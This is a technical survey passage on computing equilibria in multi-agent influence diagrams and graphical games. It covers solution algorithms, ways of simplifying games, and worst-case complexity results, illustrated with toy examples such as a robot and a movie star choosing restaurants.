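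This family suits the method very well because no pair relies on any agent outside the pair. The nine-agent diagram therefore gives four separate two-player games, in which every player tosses a fair coin, and each additional pair adds only one more small game. The remaining agent relies on all the others and is solved last. The other eight all choose heads with probability 1/256, so heads is worth 1/256 to this agent and tails is worth nothing. The tree has no proper subgames, because no agent sees another's choice, so a tree solver has to find all nine rules together. Unlike in the road game, the tree is small, with 2⁹ = 512 leaves, so the time saved comes from separating the players rather than from avoiding a huge tree.

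A small change to the payoffs would remove this gain. If the ninth agent's choice even slightly affected the payoff of one player in each pair, every pair would rely on the ninth agent, who already relies on every pair. All nine decisions would then form one component, and step 4 would mean solving the entire game. Fox notes that the diagram and the tree take a comparable time when neither has a proper subgame.

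### Passing a component to a game-tree solver

The algorithm does not specify how to solve the game inside each component. The simplest option is to convert that game to a tree, as Koller and Milch did. Hammond and colleagues automated this in PyCID, an open-source Python library that Fox also used for the nine-agent experiment.

PyCID works through the subgames of a diagram, starting with those that contain no smaller ones. If a subgame has only one unsolved decision, PyCID chooses the best action in each context. If it has several, PyCID converts the subgame to a tree and passes it to Gambit. The tree needs to branch only on the unsolved decisions and on what the agents observe when making them. According to Hammond and colleagues, solving the game this way is never slower than solving the tree of the whole game, and is often exponentially faster.

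Koller and Milch's algorithm returns one equilibrium, whereas PyCID looks for as many as it can. According to Fox's thesis, in 2024 it was guaranteed to find

- every subgame-perfect equilibrium in pure policies, for any MAID;
- every Nash equilibrium, if the smallest proper subgame has at most two agents;
- at least one Nash equilibrium in a game with any number of agents.

The second condition is puzzling as worded, since a game with a small subgame can also have a large component. It presumably means that every part Gambit has to solve must have at most two agents.

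### Following a path from an easier game

Converting a component to a tree discards the independencies inside it. Koller and Milch called how to use these independencies the most pressing open question about their algorithm. Blum and colleagues answered it with a continuation method they adapted from work by the game theorists Srihari Govindan and Robert Wilson.

A continuation method starts from an easy problem and gradually changes it into the hard one. Here, the easy problem is the original game with a bonus added for each action, which the agent receives whatever the others do. If the bonuses are large enough, the only equilibrium is for each agent to take the action with the largest bonus. The method then reduces the bonuses and adjusts the policies so that they stay in equilibrium. Once the bonuses reach zero, the policies are an equilibrium of the original game.

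The equation is easiest to read when each agent chooses a single action without observing anything. Let σ be the list of the agents' probabilities, b the list of bonuses, and λ the fraction of the bonuses that the agents currently receive. We also need two functions.

- V(σ) gives, for each action, what its owner would expect from taking it while the other agents follow σ.
- R(w) takes any list of numbers w and returns the nearest list that is a valid policy profile.

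A profile σ is an equilibrium exactly when R(σ + V(σ)) = σ. Suppose the robot wants to eat where the movie star does, and a meeting is worth 1 to it and a miss 0. If both toss a fair coin, each restaurant is worth 1/2 to the robot. Adding these values to the robot's probabilities (1/2, 1/2) gives (1, 1), and the nearest pair of probabilities is (1/2, 1/2) again. If the star instead chose the first restaurant three-quarters of the time, the sum would be (5/4, 3/4) and the nearest pair of probabilities would be (3/4, 1/4), so tossing a coin would no longer be a best response for the robot.

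With the bonuses included, the method follows the solutions of

F(w, λ) = w − R(w) − (V(R(w)) + λb) = 0.

Whenever this equation holds, R(w) is an equilibrium of the game with bonuses λb.

We can trace the whole path in the restaurant game. Suppose avoiding the robot is worth 1 to the star, and choosing the first restaurant earns the robot a bonus of 2 and the star a bonus of 4.

| Stage | Robot's probability of choosing the first restaurant | Star's probability of choosing the first restaurant |
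|---|---|---|
| λ falls from 1 to 1/4 | 1 | 1 |
| λ stays at 1/4 | 1 | falls from 1 to 1/4 |
| λ falls from 1/4 to 0 | 1/2 + 2λ | 1/2 − λ |

At first, the star's bonus outweighs its dislike of the robot. At λ = 1/4 the bonus and the dislike are equal, so the star is indifferent and its policy can change while the bonuses stay the same. Once the star is likely enough to choose the second restaurant, the robot becomes indifferent too. The two policies then change together until both agents choose each restaurant with probability 1/2.

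In two-player games the path consists of straight segments like these, and the algorithm can jump from corner to corner. With more players the path curves, so the algorithm has to take small steps. At each step it chooses changes dw and dλ that keep F at zero:

∇_w F · dw + ∇_λ F · dλ = 0

where ∇_w F and ∇_λ F contain the rates at which F changes with w and λ. The path can double back, with λ rising for a while before it falls again. Govindan and Wilson proved that, for almost every choice of bonuses, the path reaches λ = 0 at least once. If the algorithm continues past the first equilibrium, it may find others, and a complete run finds an odd number of them.

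An agent in a MAID may make several decisions, so its expected utility is not linear in its behavioural policy. Blum and colleagues therefore describe the policy by the probabilities of whole sequences of the agent's choices, each calculated by multiplying the agent's own probabilities at every decision in the sequence. Expected utility is linear in these products, and the equation for F keeps its form. This description requires perfect recall.

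An agent could do anything in a context that never arises, so the path might branch. The method prevents this by requiring a small minimum probability for every sequence. As the minimum goes to zero, the equilibria approach trembling-hand perfect ones.

### How the graph speeds up each step

The slowest part of a step is calculating how V changes with σ. This requires the expected payoff to one agent when it takes an action a, another agent takes an action a′, and everyone else follows σ. In a game without structure, calculating this payoff means summing over every combination of the other agents' actions, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of agents.

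In a MAID, the corresponding quantities are expectations in a Bayesian network. Blum and colleagues calculate them with a standard technique called a clique tree, which groups the variables into overlapping clusters and connects the clusters in a tree. Each cluster has a table of probabilities for its own variables, and the algorithm combines information from different clusters by passing it along the tree. One step's calculation of how V changes takes time of the order of

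ℓ²d³ + u·n·d⁴

where ℓ is the number of clusters, d is the number of entries in the largest cluster's table, u is the number of utility variables and n is the number of agents. The table size d grows exponentially with the number of variables in the cluster, and the treewidth of the network determines how small the largest cluster can be.

In a road or a chain, the clusters can stay the same size as the number of agents grows. The matrix calculations then take most of the time, and the time for each step grows with the cube of the game's size. Long memories reduce this advantage. An agent with perfect recall remembers all its earlier choices and observations at its last decision, and one cluster has to contain them all.

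Blum and colleagues tested the method on two kinds of game in which all the decisions form a single component, so solving components separately could not help. In the first, up to 21 agents stand in a chain, and each agent's payoff depends on its own action and its neighbours'. In the second, up to nine landowners each make a plan, receive an unreliable report of a neighbour's plan, and then build; they are penalised for departing from their own plan. The method solved games of every size they tried, and its policies satisfied the equilibrium conditions to within 10⁻¹².

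Gambit and a game-tree version of the continuation method could run only on the smaller games, because the larger ones needed too much time and memory. The game tree for nine landowners would have about 67 million leaves. The continuation method can also solve the games that component-by-component solution produces, so the two methods can be combined.

Each step is fast when the clusters are small, but nobody had a general bound on the number of steps, so there was no polynomial bound on the total running time. In games with random payoffs, Blum and colleagues found that the number of steps grew roughly in proportion to the number of agents when they used a fixed number of steps for each segment of the path. Because the algorithm moves in discrete steps, errors build up and take it off the path. One of the corrections changes the bonuses partway through, which invalidates the proof that the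 path reaches an equilibrium. The algorithm then occasionally cycles and has to restart with new bonuses. This happened in only two of the chain games, but the games with eight landowners needed 1.2 restarts on average.

### Removing observations before solving

We can often simplify a game before solving any of it. Each observation at a decision multiplies the number of contexts for that decision, so removing useless observations can make the game exponentially smaller.

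Milch and Koller call a set of observations ignorable at a decision if, whatever the probabilities, payoffs and other decision rules, the agent has an optimal rule that does not use those observations. They proved that a set X of observations is ignorable at a decision D exactly when X is d-separated from the agent's utilities downstream of D, given D and the other observations at D.

Removing ignorable observations one decision at a time until none are left can miss observations that agents could ignore together. Suppose that the robot and the movie star can both see which restaurant has the prettier sign, though neither cares about signs. Neither can ignore the signs while the other might use them to choose, so the procedure removes neither observation. Yet if both agents ignored the signs, neither would have a reason to start using them.

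Milch and Koller's second procedure therefore starts by removing every observation, then puts back those that agents could use. In the version of the road game where owners see every building to the north, removing observations one decision at a time achieves nothing, because each owner wants to predict the decision across the road, and that owner might be responding to any of those buildings. The second procedure restores only an owner's observations of their own land's suitability and the two buildings immediately to the north. Every owner then has at most 27 contexts, whereas an owner in the tenth row would otherwise have over a billion.

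If every agent has sufficient recall, any equilibrium of the simplified game is also an equilibrium of the original. The simplification never adds edges to the relevance graph, so its components cannot grow.

Milch and Koller use a forgetful movie star to explain the need for sufficient recall. The star chooses a restaurant tonight and again next week, but by then has forgotten the first choice. The star mainly wants to avoid a robot tonight, but also gets a reward for choosing the same restaurant twice. The star knows which restaurant sponsored this year's winning youth baseball team, but the robot does not.

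The original game has an equilibrium in which the star always goes to the sponsor's restaurant and the robot chooses at random. The sponsor's identity works like a private coin toss that the star remembers. But if we remove this observation from both of the star's decisions, restoring it at only one doesn't help, so the procedure leaves it out. Milch and Koller state that in the simplified game's only equilibrium, everyone chooses at random each time. This is not an equilibrium, because the star would do better to pick one restaurant and go there both times. The robot could then follow, so the simplified game has no behavioural equilibrium, for the same reason that forgetful pennies has none.

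### Removing decisions that serve no purpose

Some decisions can also be removed. Pfeffer and Gal (2007), in *On the Reasoning Patterns of Agents in Games*, asked when an agent has any reason to care what it chooses. They considered policies that distinguish between observations only when the distinction makes a difference to the agent. Under such policies, every decision that an agent cares about fits at least one of four patterns:

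- **Direct effect:** the decision influences the agent's payoff without going through anyone else's decision.
- **Manipulation:** the agent influences another agent's payoff, and so how that agent acts, which in turn affects the first agent.
- **Signalling:** the agent knows something that matters to both itself and another agent, and its action can convey this information to the other.
- **Revealing or denying:** the agent controls whether another agent finds out something that the other wants to know.

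In the job-market game, education has a direct effect through its cost and can also signal the worker's temperament. The firm's hiring decision has a direct effect.

In *Using Reasoning Patterns to Simplify Games*, Antos and Pfeffer (2008) turned this result into an algorithm. It finds decisions that fit none of the patterns, removes their observations, and replaces these decisions with random choices in which every action is equally likely. It then removes ignorable observations from the remaining decisions. Each removal may make others possible, so the algorithm repeats both steps until nothing changes. The algorithm takes polynomial time and preserves at least one equilibrium. In *Identifying Reasoning Patterns in Games*, they suggest that a list of the patterns in a game could also help people design computer agents that interact with humans.

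One example is a card game with three players, A, B and C. A card is high, medium or low with equal probability. A and C see it, and each tells B a value, which may be false. B then guesses the card and wins $30 if the guess is right. A gets $10 if B guesses high, $5 for medium and $1 for low, whatever the card is. C gets $30 if the value it told B differs from B's guess.

A's payoff does not depend on the card, so A has no reason to say different things about different cards. The algorithm therefore replaces A's decision with a random choice, and B can ignore A. C then has no use for the card either, so B can ignore C as well. One tree with 81 leaves becomes two trees with nine leaves each. With n players like C, one tree with 3ⁿ⁺³ leaves becomes n + 1 trees with nine leaves each.

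### Losing the best equilibrium

Both kinds of simplification can remove equilibria that the agents would prefer. In the simplified card game, everyone chooses at random, and on average A gets $5.33, B gets $10 and C gets $20. The original game has another equilibrium, in which A always says "high", B always believes A, and C names medium or low at random. A and C do better in this equilibrium, getting $10 and $30, while B still gets $10 because the card is high a third of the time. (Antos and Pfeffer print slightly different amounts, which do not follow from their rules.)

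Milch and Koller give an example where the lost equilibrium is useful because one agent passes on information. The movie star no longer minds the robot and only wants the best food, but doesn't know which restaurant has it. The robot knows, and only wants to eat where the star eats. The star sees where the robot goes before choosing. In the equilibrium that is best for both, the robot goes to the restaurant with the better food and the star follows.

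However, the robot's knowledge of the food is ignorable, because if the star will follow the robot anywhere, the robot does equally well by choosing at random. Once the procedure removes this observation, the star can no longer learn anything about the food from the robot's choice, and so has no reason to follow. If each restaurant is equally likely to be the better one, the star now gets the better meal only half the time.

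Information passes the test for being ignorable if the agent who has it could do equally well without it, even if other agents benefit when that agent uses it. Milch and Koller suggested a stricter test, under which information would be ignorable only if no one would care if the agent ignored it, but they left its definition to future work.

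## How hard are the basic questions in the worst case?

Roads and chains are easy to solve because of their shape, and other diagrams can be much harder. Fox and colleagues studied how hard three yes-or-no questions can become:

1. Against fixed policies for the other agents, can agent i get an expected utility above q?
2. Is a given policy profile a Nash equilibrium?
3. Does the game have a Nash equilibrium in behavioural policies?

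A worst-case result describes the hardest games of each size, so games that arise in practice may be easier. The result also depends on how we measure size. Fox and colleagues count the variables and assume that each has few parents, which keeps the probability tables small. That assumption matters a great deal for question 3.

### Classes of difficulty

A program runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. Complexity theorists sort questions into classes by the computing resources needed to answer them.

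- P contains the questions that a program can answer in polynomial time.
- NP contains the questions where every "yes" has a short piece of evidence that a program can check in polynomial time. An example is whether any setting of the variables makes a logical formula true. The evidence is the setting.
- coNP is the same with "no" in place of "yes".
- PP contains questions about majorities, such as whether more than half of all settings make a formula true. Deciding whether an event in a Bayesian network has a probability above some threshold is a question of this kind.
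- NEXPTIME resembles NP, but the evidence may be exponentially long and checking it may take exponential time.

A superscript stands for an oracle, an imaginary subroutine that answers any question from the class it names in one step. NP^PP contains the questions where a program can check the evidence for a "yes" in polynomial time if it can call a PP oracle. A question is hard for a class if every question in the class translates into it in polynomial time, and complete if it also belongs to the class. No polynomial-time program can answer a NEXPTIME-hard question. Researchers widely believe the same about questions that are hard for the other classes, but have not proved it.

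### Can an agent do better than q?

This question is NP^PP-complete. A pure policy with expected utility above q proves that the answer is "yes". Randomising cannot do better than the best pure policy unless the agent is absent-minded. The PP subroutine can check whether a policy exceeds q because this only requires inference in a Bayesian network.

The hardness proof starts from a logical formula whose variables are split into two groups. Deciding whether some setting of the first group makes the formula true under more than half the settings of the second is NP^PP-complete. This problem translates directly into a diagram in which the agent sets the first group and fair coins set the second. The agent gets 1 if the formula is true and 0 otherwise, and q is 1/2.

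The question becomes easier if the diagram has a small treewidth, because inference takes polynomial time when treewidth has a fixed limit. Treewidth is found by ignoring the direction of the arrows, linking any two variables that share a child, and then adding links until every loop of four or more variables has a shortcut. The added links are chosen to make the largest group of mutually linked variables as small as possible, and the treewidth is the size of that group minus one. In the job-market game it is 3, because temperament, education, the job and the worker's payoff are all linked to each other. If the plots formed a square grid instead of lying along a road, the treewidth would grow with the side of the square.

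With such a limit, the agent's question is NP-complete. A program can check a policy without the PP subroutine, but finding a good policy can still be hard. Fox and colleagues prove this from the problem of satisfying as many conditions as possible from a list, with conditions such as "x₁ is true or x₄ is false". One way to turn this problem into a diagram is to let the agent choose each x without seeing its other choices, while chance picks one condition from the list. A chain of variables carries the condition along and compares it with one choice at a time, and the agent gets 1 if any choice satisfies it. The expected utility is the share of conditions that hold. Each step of the chain involves only three variables, so the treewidth is 2.

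If the agent has a bounded number of decisions, each with a bounded number of observations, the question is PP-complete. There are then only a fixed number of pure policies to compare, and the remaining difficulty is inference. If the agent has no decisions, the question is just inference.

The limit on observations is there because the number of possible decision rules grows very quickly with each added observation. A yes-or-no decision with five yes-or-no observations has 2⁵ = 32 contexts and 2³² pure rules, or about 4.3 billion. With ten observations, it has 1,024 contexts and about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸ pure rules.

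A program that can answer the yes-or-no question quickly can also find a best response. It first varies q to find the highest value the agent can achieve. Then, for each decision in turn, it looks for a rule that still allows this value. In their proof, Fox and colleagues try every rule. The number of tests is bounded if observations are bounded, but it could be 4.3 billion for one decision. Fixing the action in one context at a time would take only 32 tests for the same decision.

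### One agent with a limited memory

When the other agents' policies are fixed, the agent faces a limited-memory influence diagram, which is an ordinary influence diagram except that the agent may forget things. Khaled and Hansen (2013), in *Solving Limited-Memory Influence Diagrams Using Branch-and-Bound Search*, explain that such a diagram drops the traditional requirements that decisions come in a fixed order and that the agent never forgets. Letting a decision depend on only a few earlier observations may give a worse policy, but one that is easier to find.

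Mauá, de Campos and Zaffalon (2011), in *Solving Limited Memory Influence Diagrams*, proved that finding the best policy is NP-hard even if the treewidth is small and each variable has few possible values. According to *The Complexity of Approximately Solving Influence Diagrams* (2012), the problem is NP-hard even at treewidth 2 when the decisions observe nothing. In that case each decision has a single context, and the difficulty comes entirely from coordinating the choices. Twenty such yes-or-no decisions allow 2²⁰ policies, about a million.

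Under the same limits on treewidth and values, a policy close to the best is much easier to find. Mauá and colleagues give a method whose running time is polynomial in the size of the diagram and the precision required. They also show that no efficient method of this kind exists without the limit on values. Their exact algorithm, which lacks this speed guarantee, outperformed the best existing one on random problems with up to 150 variables and 10⁶⁴ policies.

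This also helps us check equilibria. In a MAID with small treewidth and few values per variable, we can estimate each agent's best response to the rest of a profile and see whether any agent could gain much by switching, though an exact check is harder.

### Is this profile an equilibrium?

Fox and colleagues show that question 2 is coNP^PP-complete. A "no" answer can be verified by naming an agent and a better policy for it, then using the PP subroutine to compare the expected utilities of the two policies. The problem is already hard with one agent, who chooses between a sure payoff of q and playing the game built from the formula. Taking q is an equilibrium exactly when the agent's expected utility from playing cannot exceed q.

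With a limit on treewidth, the question is coNP-complete. Removing all chance variables does not make it easy either, since it remains coNP-hard.

Fox and colleagues also state that the question stays coNP^PP-hard in games with sufficient information, which have no strategic cycles. This is doubtful if each decision rule is given as a table. Without cycles, we can find an agent's best response by backward induction, comparing the actions in each context. The contexts are the rows of the tables in the profile, so there are at most as many as the size of the input. A polynomial-time program with a PP subroutine can therefore answer the question, which puts it in P^PP. If the published claim were also true, coNP^PP would equal P^PP, which would be a major discovery.

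The proof sketch uses games with one agent. But in the game built from a formula, each of the agent's choices relies on the others, so these dependencies form cycles. Letting each choice observe all earlier ones would remove the cycles, but then each table would have twice as many rows as the one before. The claim could still hold for policies stored in compressed form.

Games without cycles are still at least as hard as inference. Suppose an agent makes a single decision between a sure payoff of 1/2 and a gamble with a payoff of 1 if a formula over random variables is true. To decide whether the gamble is optimal, we have to know whether at least half of the variables' settings make the formula true.

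### Does an equilibrium exist?

If every agent has sufficient recall, the answer to question 3 is always "yes". For other games, Fox and colleagues state that the question is NEXPTIME-hard, and NEXPTIME-complete if there are no chance variables. Fox's thesis repeats the result with the same short proof sketch.

The sketch borrows from *Partial Order Games* (Zahoransky, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2021). A partial order game is in effect a MAID without chance variables, in which each decision observes certain earlier decisions, every rule is pure, and payoffs may depend on all the actions together. Even a small game has many more policy profiles than outcomes. One example has four yes-or-no decisions, of which the first observes nothing, two observe one earlier decision each, and one observes two. These decisions have 2, 4, 4 and 16 possible rules respectively, so there are 512 policy profiles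 but only 2⁴ = 16 outcomes.

The hardness comes from a game between a player called Black and a team of two called White. Black sets two lists of yes-or-no variables. Each member of White sees only one of the lists and sets some variables of their own in reply. Black wants a certain formula to be true and White wants it to be false. Deciding whether White has a pair of rules that always wins is NEXPTIME-complete. If each list has twenty variables, each rule has to cover over a million possible settings of its list, and the two rules have to work together although neither member sees the other's list. Deciding whether a partial order game has an equilibrium is just as hard because the answer can depend on whether such a pair of rules exists.

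### What the existence result covers

The published argument does not establish the result for behavioural policies. Zahoransky and colleagues state that their theorem concerns equilibria in pure strategies. Fox and colleagues argue for membership in NEXPTIME by counting the possible policy profiles, which works only for pure policies because there are infinitely many behavioural ones. The hardness argument is also limited to pure policies. A game without a pure equilibrium may still have a behavioural one, as in the example of the robot and the movie star, so the answer for pure policies does not settle the answer for behavioural ones.

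The result also conflicts with the assumption that each variable has few parents. White's rules are hard to find because each member observes a long list. With short lists, a pure profile is short enough for a program to guess and then check whether it is an equilibrium, which is question 2. For example, a hundred yes-or-no decisions with five yes-or-no observations each have 3,200 contexts in total, so a pure profile takes 3,200 bits. Guessing and checking needs only polynomial memory, whereas NEXPTIME-hard problems are thought to need more.

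In a partial order game with n yes-or-no decisions, a payoff may depend on all n actions, so its full table may need 2ⁿ rows. Zahoransky and colleagues avoid this by storing payoffs and strategies as logical circuits. Their result therefore applies to games in this compressed form and does not transfer to diagrams with small written-out tables.

Zahoransky and colleagues found that deciding whether a pure equilibrium exists is complete for Σ₂^P, which is NP with an NP subroutine, even if no decision observes anything. A typical question in this class is whether some choice exists that no reply can defeat. Here, the choice is a profile and the reply is an agent's switch to a better policy. For diagrams with small treewidth, this question also belongs to Σ₂^P, because a program can guess a profile and use an NP subroutine to look for a profitable switch.

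### Inference, decision rules and mutual dependence

The difficulty in all these results has three sources. Inference is hard if the treewidth is large. Decision rules can be too large to write down if agents observe many variables. Even when inference is easy and the rules are small, it can be hard to coordinate choices that depend on each other, as in the chain that tests a list of conditions.

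Fox and colleagues identify a case that avoids all three. Backward induction finds a pure equilibrium in polynomial time if the game has sufficient information, each decision has a bounded number of observations, and question 1 can be answered in polynomial time.

For diagrams whose variables have few values, a limit on treewidth can replace the last two conditions. The variables that an agent observes at a decision are all parents of that decision, so they are linked to it and to each other. A decision with five observations therefore gives the diagram a treewidth of at least 5, so limiting treewidth also limits the number of observations. If there are no cycles, each step of working backwards then takes only a few easy calculations. The game with the taxi's quota and the discount is an example.

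### Game trees and real numbers

For behavioural policies, the clearest results on existence come from game trees with imperfect recall. They involve a different kind of class because a policy consists of real numbers. ∃R contains the questions that translate into whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. For example, asking whether the absent-minded driver can get at least 1.3 means asking whether some e between 0 and 1 satisfies

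1 + 2e − 3e² ≥ 1.3.

In *A Bridge between Polynomial Optimization and Games with Imperfect Recall* (2020), Gimbert, Paul and Srivathsan show that one-player games with imperfect recall correspond to polynomials in several variables. They prove that deciding whether the player can get a positive payoff is ∃R-complete.

Such questions may not have the kind of evidence that NP requires. In the absent-minded pennies game, Bob's equilibrium policy in the causal sense is to leave the coin alone with probability (√5 − 1)/2, which is irrational, so no finite string of digits gives it exactly. Fox and colleagues' argument that question 1 is in NP^PP also assumes that some pure policy is optimal, so it does not cover absent-minded agents.

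The one-player problem is back in NP if approximate answers are allowed. Tewolde and colleagues consider whether a player can reach a target payoff or must fall short of it by at least ε. They combine their earlier work with a 1992 result by Daphne Koller and Nimrod Megiddo to show that this problem is NP-complete. With payoffs between 0 and 1, it remains NP-hard for any fixed ε below 1/8. This is consistent with the fast approximation for limited-memory diagrams, which needs small treewidth and few values per variable, because a chance move in a game tree can have any number of outcomes.

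Tewolde and colleagues also prove that deciding whether a behavioural equilibrium exists is ∃R-hard, even in two-player zero-sum games where only one player has imperfect recall. Their proof combines two games. In one, it is hard to decide whether the first player can secure at least 0. The other is the forgetful penalty shoot-out, which has no equilibrium and lets the shooter secure exactly 0. The second player moves first and can either stop, which gives both players 0, or continue, after which chance picks one of the two games.

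If the second player continues with any positive probability, the players may reach the shoot-out, where they cannot both play best responses. So in any equilibrium the second player must stop. Stopping is a best response only if the first player's policy secures at least 0 on average across the two games. Such a policy exists exactly when the first player can secure at least 0 in the hard game, so deciding whether the combined game has an equilibrium also decides whether the first player can do this.

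The existence question belongs to a larger class, ∃∀R, which asks whether some real numbers satisfy a condition for all values of other real numbers. The question fits this form because an equilibrium is a profile that satisfies an inequality for every alternative policy. Its exact difficulty lies somewhere between ∃R and ∃∀R. *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024) lists a similar gap for deciding whether a player in a zero-sum game can secure a non-negative payoff.

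Deciding whether an equilibrium exists is hard even when no player is absent-minded. Tewolde and colleagues show that even in such games, it is Σ₂^P-complete to distinguish those with an exact equilibrium from those without even an approximate one. *Solution Concepts in A-Loss Recall Games* (2016) proves that problems related to existence are also NP-hard when players forget only their own actions, as Bob does in forgetful pennies.

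These results should carry over to diagrams that store their probabilities in small trees, because Hammond and colleagues' conversion then preserves the equilibria without taking more space. So question 3 is hard for behavioural policies, although nobody has shown that it is NEXPTIME-hard. Methods that are efficient for game trees carry over less well, because a game tree can be exponentially larger than its diagram.

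### Easier cases with imperfect recall

Tewolde and colleagues give an algorithm that finds an approximate equilibrium whenever an exact one exists. It repeatedly divides up the space of policies and tests which regions contain an equilibrium. The bound on its running time has m² in an exponent, where m is the total number of actions across all contexts. The time is polynomial for any fixed m, but even in forgetful pennies m is 6, so m² is 36.

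Weaker kinds of equilibrium can be much easier to find. Testing whether a profile is a multiselves equilibrium in the causal sense takes polynomial time, because it only requires checking each pure action in each context. Finding one is PPAD-complete, as is finding a Nash equilibrium in a normal-form game. Under the evidential version, however, an absent-minded agent's payoff is a general polynomial in its decision rule, and deciding whether an equilibrium exists is again ∃R-hard.

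In *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation*, Carminati, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study two-player zero-sum games in which players may forget but always know how many moves have taken place, which rules out absent-mindedness. They prove that computing the policy that guarantees a player the most is Σ₂^P-complete for behavioural policies and Δ₂^P-complete for mixed policies, where players randomise once at the start. Δ₂^P is P with an NP subroutine and is thought to be smaller than Σ₂^P. Allowing mixed policies therefore probably makes these games easier to solve, and it also guarantees an equilibrium.

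Their method turns the game into an equivalent one with perfect recall. Its cost depends on a number k that measures how much information a player can forget. If the tree has H nodes and at most b actions at each decision, a player's policies fit into a structure of size proportional to

H(b + 1)^(k + 1).

With two actions per decision, the factor multiplying H is 9 for k = 1, 729 for k = 5 and 177,147 for k = 10. Carminati and colleagues show that, under a standard assumption about the difficulty of logical formulas, no method can eliminate the dependence on b, even with one player.

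*Certifying Concavity and Monotonicity in Games via Sum-of-Squares Hierarchies* shows that, for games with imperfect recall, it is hard to check the concavity condition that guarantees a behavioural equilibrium. Even when an equilibrium exists, it can be hard to decide whether there is a good one. According to *On the Complexity of the Optimal Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games* (2025), it is ∃R-complete to decide whether a game tree with many players and chance moves has a Nash equilibrium whose value reaches a given target.

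The 2026 results do not close the gap between ∃R and ∃∀R, because Carminati and colleagues exclude absent-mindedness and Zheng and colleagues give algorithms but no new bounds on the existence problem. No later paper appears to have closed the gap, or to have determined exactly how hard question 3 is for behavioural policies in diagrams with small tables.

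## What do graphical games show about cycles and difficulty?

If every agent makes only one decision, the game has sufficient recall, so an equilibrium in behavioural policies always exists. Finding one can still be hard, and much of the evidence for this comes from graphical games, a simpler format than influence diagrams.

Kearns, Littman and Singh (2001) introduced graphical games in *Graphical Models for Game Theory* to represent situations where many agents act at the same time. Each agent is a node in a graph, and its payoff depends only on its own action and its neighbours' actions. Suppose 30 agents each have two actions and three neighbours. Each agent's payoff table covers the actions of four agents and has 2⁴ = 16 entries, so the whole game takes 480 numbers. Without the graph, each table would cover the actions of all 30 agents, and the game would take 30 × 2³⁰ numbers, about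 32 billion.

### Graphical games as influence diagrams

Blum and colleagues point out that every graphical game is a trivial MAID. Each agent has one utility variable and one decision, which it makes without observing anything. The parents of the utility variable are the agent's own decision and those of its neighbours.

In such a diagram, one agent's decision relies on another's exactly when the other agent's action appears in the first agent's payoff table. Every other path between the two decisions passes through some agent's payoff, which is an unobserved collider. Neighbours who affect each other's payoffs therefore form a strategic cycle. If the graph is connected and all influence is mutual, every decision belongs to the same component.

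In the road game, each pair of facing plots is a separate component because the pairs build in turn. If all ten owners built at the same time, each would also rely on the neighbour to the north. All ten decisions would then form one component, so solving components separately would save no computation.

If influence runs one way and never leads back to its start, there are no cycles. Working backwards then gives a pure equilibrium quickly.

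### Passing messages along a tree

Kearns and colleagues found a method for computing equilibria on trees, where linked agents may influence each other but the links form no loops. When each agent has two actions, a number between 0 and 1 describes its policy.

1. Choose any agent as the root.
2. Starting from the leaves, each agent U sends a table to the next agent V on the way to the root. The table covers every pair of policies (v, u). It marks a pair "yes" if, when V uses v, all the agents on U's side of the tree can play best responses while U uses u.
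3. V combines the tables it receives. For the next agent W, it marks (w, v) "yes" if its other neighbours have policies that are compatible with v and to which, together with w, v is a best response.
4. The root picks a policy that is still possible. A second pass goes back towards the leaves and gives each agent a policy that fits.

In the game where the robot wants to meet the movie star, let the star be the root, and let v and u be the probabilities that the star and the robot choose the first restaurant. The robot's table allows only u = 0 if v < 1/2, only u = 1 if v > 1/2, and any u if v = 1/2. No v other than 1/2 can be part of an equilibrium, because the robot would go to the restaurant the star is more likely to choose, and the star should then avoid it. At v = 1/2 the robot can choose u = 1/2, which makes the star indifferent, so u = v = 1/2 is the equilibrium.

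A computer cannot store an entry for every pair of real numbers. The approximate version therefore restricts policies to multiples of a small step τ and accepts any profile in which no agent could gain more than ε by switching. If the largest payoff table covers k agents and payoffs lie between −1 and 1, it is enough that

τ ≤ ε / (2^(k+2) · k log₂ k).

A second limit on τ matters only if ε is large. In a long chain, k is 3, so ε = 0.05 requires steps of about 0.0003 and tables with roughly nine million entries. The formula does not include the number of agents, so longer chains need more tables but not larger ones.

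Kearns and colleagues state that the running time is polynomial in 1/ε, the number of agents and 2ᵏ. Their own count of the work at each agent grows faster than this bound, and *On Sparse Discretization for Graphical Games* (2014) gives a factor of the order of 2^(k²) for fixed ε. The running time is still polynomial if the number of neighbours has a fixed limit. The method can also look for an approximate equilibrium that is best for a chosen agent, for the total payoff or for the worst-off agent.

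Merging agents can sometimes turn a graph with loops into a tree. For example, if we treat each pair of facing owners on the road as one node with nine joint actions, the road becomes a chain of pairs. The amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of agents in the largest merged node.

### Why exact versions can take exponential time

The exact version stores each table as rectangles in the (v, u) square. The robot's table needs three, each so thin that it is a line. Each merge can multiply the number of rectangles, and the bound for n agents is 3ⁿ, or about 206 trillion for 30 agents.

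Littman, Kearns and Singh, in *An Efficient, Exact Algorithm for Solving Tree-Structured Graphical Games*, proposed a polynomial-time algorithm for finding a single exact equilibrium. Elkind, Goldberg and Goldberg (2006), in *Nash Equilibria in Graphical Games on Trees Revisited*, showed that the algorithm's output is not always an equilibrium. They gave a correct algorithm that takes quadratic time on a path and polynomial time on any graph where agents have at most two neighbours.

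They also proved that every two-pass algorithm of this type takes exponential time on some trees, even if each agent has few neighbours and the tree has pathwidth 2. Pathwidth is like treewidth but measures how far a graph is from being a path. The result does not rule out a different kind of algorithm that finds one equilibrium without representing all of them.

### PPAD and the end of the line

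NP-hardness is poorly suited to describing the difficulty of finding an equilibrium. Many NP-hard problems are difficult partly because a solution may not exist, whereas Nash's theorem guarantees an equilibrium. Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou (2009), in *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium*, explain that proving NP-hardness in the usual way would imply NP = coNP, which few researchers believe.

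Christos Papadimitriou defined the class PPAD for search problems whose solutions are guaranteed to exist by an argument about paths in a huge directed graph. Each node has at most one arrow in and at most one arrow out, so the graph consists of separate paths and loops. If we know one node where a path starts, there must be another node where a path ends.

In the standard problem, End of the Line, each node is a string of n bits, and two small circuits calculate the next and previous nodes for any string. The task is to find an end of a path other than the known start. Following the path from that start always works, but the path may have up to 2ⁿ nodes. With 100 bits, a computer that checked a billion nodes per second could need about 40 trillion years. PPAD contains every search problem that translates into End of the Line, and a PPAD-complete problem is one of the hardest in the class.

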